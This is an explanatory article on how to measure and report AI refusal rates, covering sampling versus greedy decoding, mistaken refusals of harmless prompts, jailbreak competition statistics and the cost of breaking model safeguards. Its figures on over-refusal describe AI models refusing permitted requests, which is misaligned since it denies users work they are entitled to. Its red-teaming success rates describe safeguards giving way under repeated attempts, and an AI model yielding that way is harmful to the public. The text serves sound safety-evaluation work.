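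A greedy pass is also a good first screen because it needs only one response per prompt. In the 100-prompt example it finds the three prompts with p = 0.9, which account for 2.7 of the 4.8 expected non-refusals. If the greedy rate is already unacceptably high, the developer can start working on the problem without repeated sampling. A low greedy rate is a reason to sample, though, because a prompt refused under greedy decoding can still have a sizeable p.

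### Harmless prompts refused by mistake

A refusal test also needs harmless prompts, to catch models that refuse too much. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, along with the 200 harmful ones that Howard and colleagues used. Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart.

The same counting problems apply to harmless prompts. Let r be the chance that a model refuses a given harmless prompt. Greedy decoding turns r into 0 or 1, so it can hide occasional mistaken refusals or exaggerate frequent ones. The variance formula also holds with r in place of p.

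Repeated attempts mean something different for harmless requests, because someone who gets a mistaken refusal can try again. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmless prompts, a model refuses 10 half the time, 2 every time and the rest never. The average rate of mistaken refusals is 0.7%. Over ten attempts, 1.2% of prompts are refused at least once, but only 0.2% are refused every time. The 0.7% is the best measure of how often users meet an unnecessary refusal, and the 0.2% of what a persistent user can't get. The 1.2% mainly helps a developer find prompts to fix.

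Testers should use the same temperature and a comparable number of attempts for harmful and harmless prompts. If a test allows ten attempts at each harmful prompt but only one at each harmless prompt, it measures the harm that retries can do but not their benefit to ordinary users.

Good models now refuse so few harmless requests that a small test can't reliably tell them apart. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, those rates would produce about two refusals and one or none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 prompts, they would produce about 23 and 5, a difference of more than three standard errors.

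### How current reports count attempts

One answer per prompt is still common. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* records 36,450 responses to XSTest from 81 models on Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard, which is exactly one response from each model to each of the 450 prompts. HELM also runs a version of HarmBench. It sends the 400 harmful requests directly, without the attack methods that Mazeika and colleagues applied to them, so two HarmBench scores for the same model may come from very different tests.

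Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is clearer than most about what it counts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it reports a 1.4% chance of a break within one attempt on chemical misuse and a 2.9% chance on biological misuse. These tests include conversations with several turns, so an attempt may well be a whole conversation. In Gray Swan's public competitions, an attempt is a single user message. A rate per message is normally lower than a rate per conversation, so the two aren't directly comparable.

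The competition results also look very different depending on how they are counted. In one set covering 26 models, 2.8% of the 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once. Participants made more than 1,200 attempts each on average. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once, so many participants must have made far fewer attempts or had a much lower chance of success on each one.

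The Artificial Analysis Safety Index combines five tests and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. To reflect what a determined user could do with each model, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models itself, without safety filters. Only closed models' scores can therefore include the effect of filters. The combined score can't show how well either kind of system would keep refusing harmful requests over repeated attempts.

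Anthropic reports how often its models respond harmlessly to harmful requests and, separately, how often they mistakenly refuse harmless ones. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. In similar tests that Anthropic described in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses and had one of the lowest rates of mistaken refusal among recent models. The two measures don't always improve together. Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests, but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

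The share of responses that pass a test is closest to the average sampled rate, so it is a poor guide to what repeated attempts would find. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* calls Anthropic's test of harmful requests saturated, because Opus 4.5 had reached 99.78%. Yet 100 attempts at each request would find failures on anywhere from 0.22% of requests, if the same ones always fail, to about 20%, if all fail equally often. The test may no longer separate models by their average, but failure counts for each request could still show large differences.

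*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards reliably, rather than reporting percentages. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A cost covers both the number of attempts and the work that goes into them, but it will change with prices and attackers' skill, so it is less useful for tracking one model over time.

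### What a report should state

Readers can interpret a refusal score, and often convert it into another rate, if the report gives:

- the rate in plain words, such as "the share of prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten sampled answers", and whether an attempt means a message or a whole conversation;
- how many prompts the tester used, where they came from, and how many answers the model gave to each;
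- the model version, temperature, top-p, length limit, reasoning setting, system prompt and any filters;
- the rule for labelling answers, including gibberish and filter errors, and the judge's error rates on that model;
- a margin of error that treats repeated answers to one prompt as related;
- the number of refusals and non-refusals for every prompt, including those with none;
- the same information for harmless prompts.
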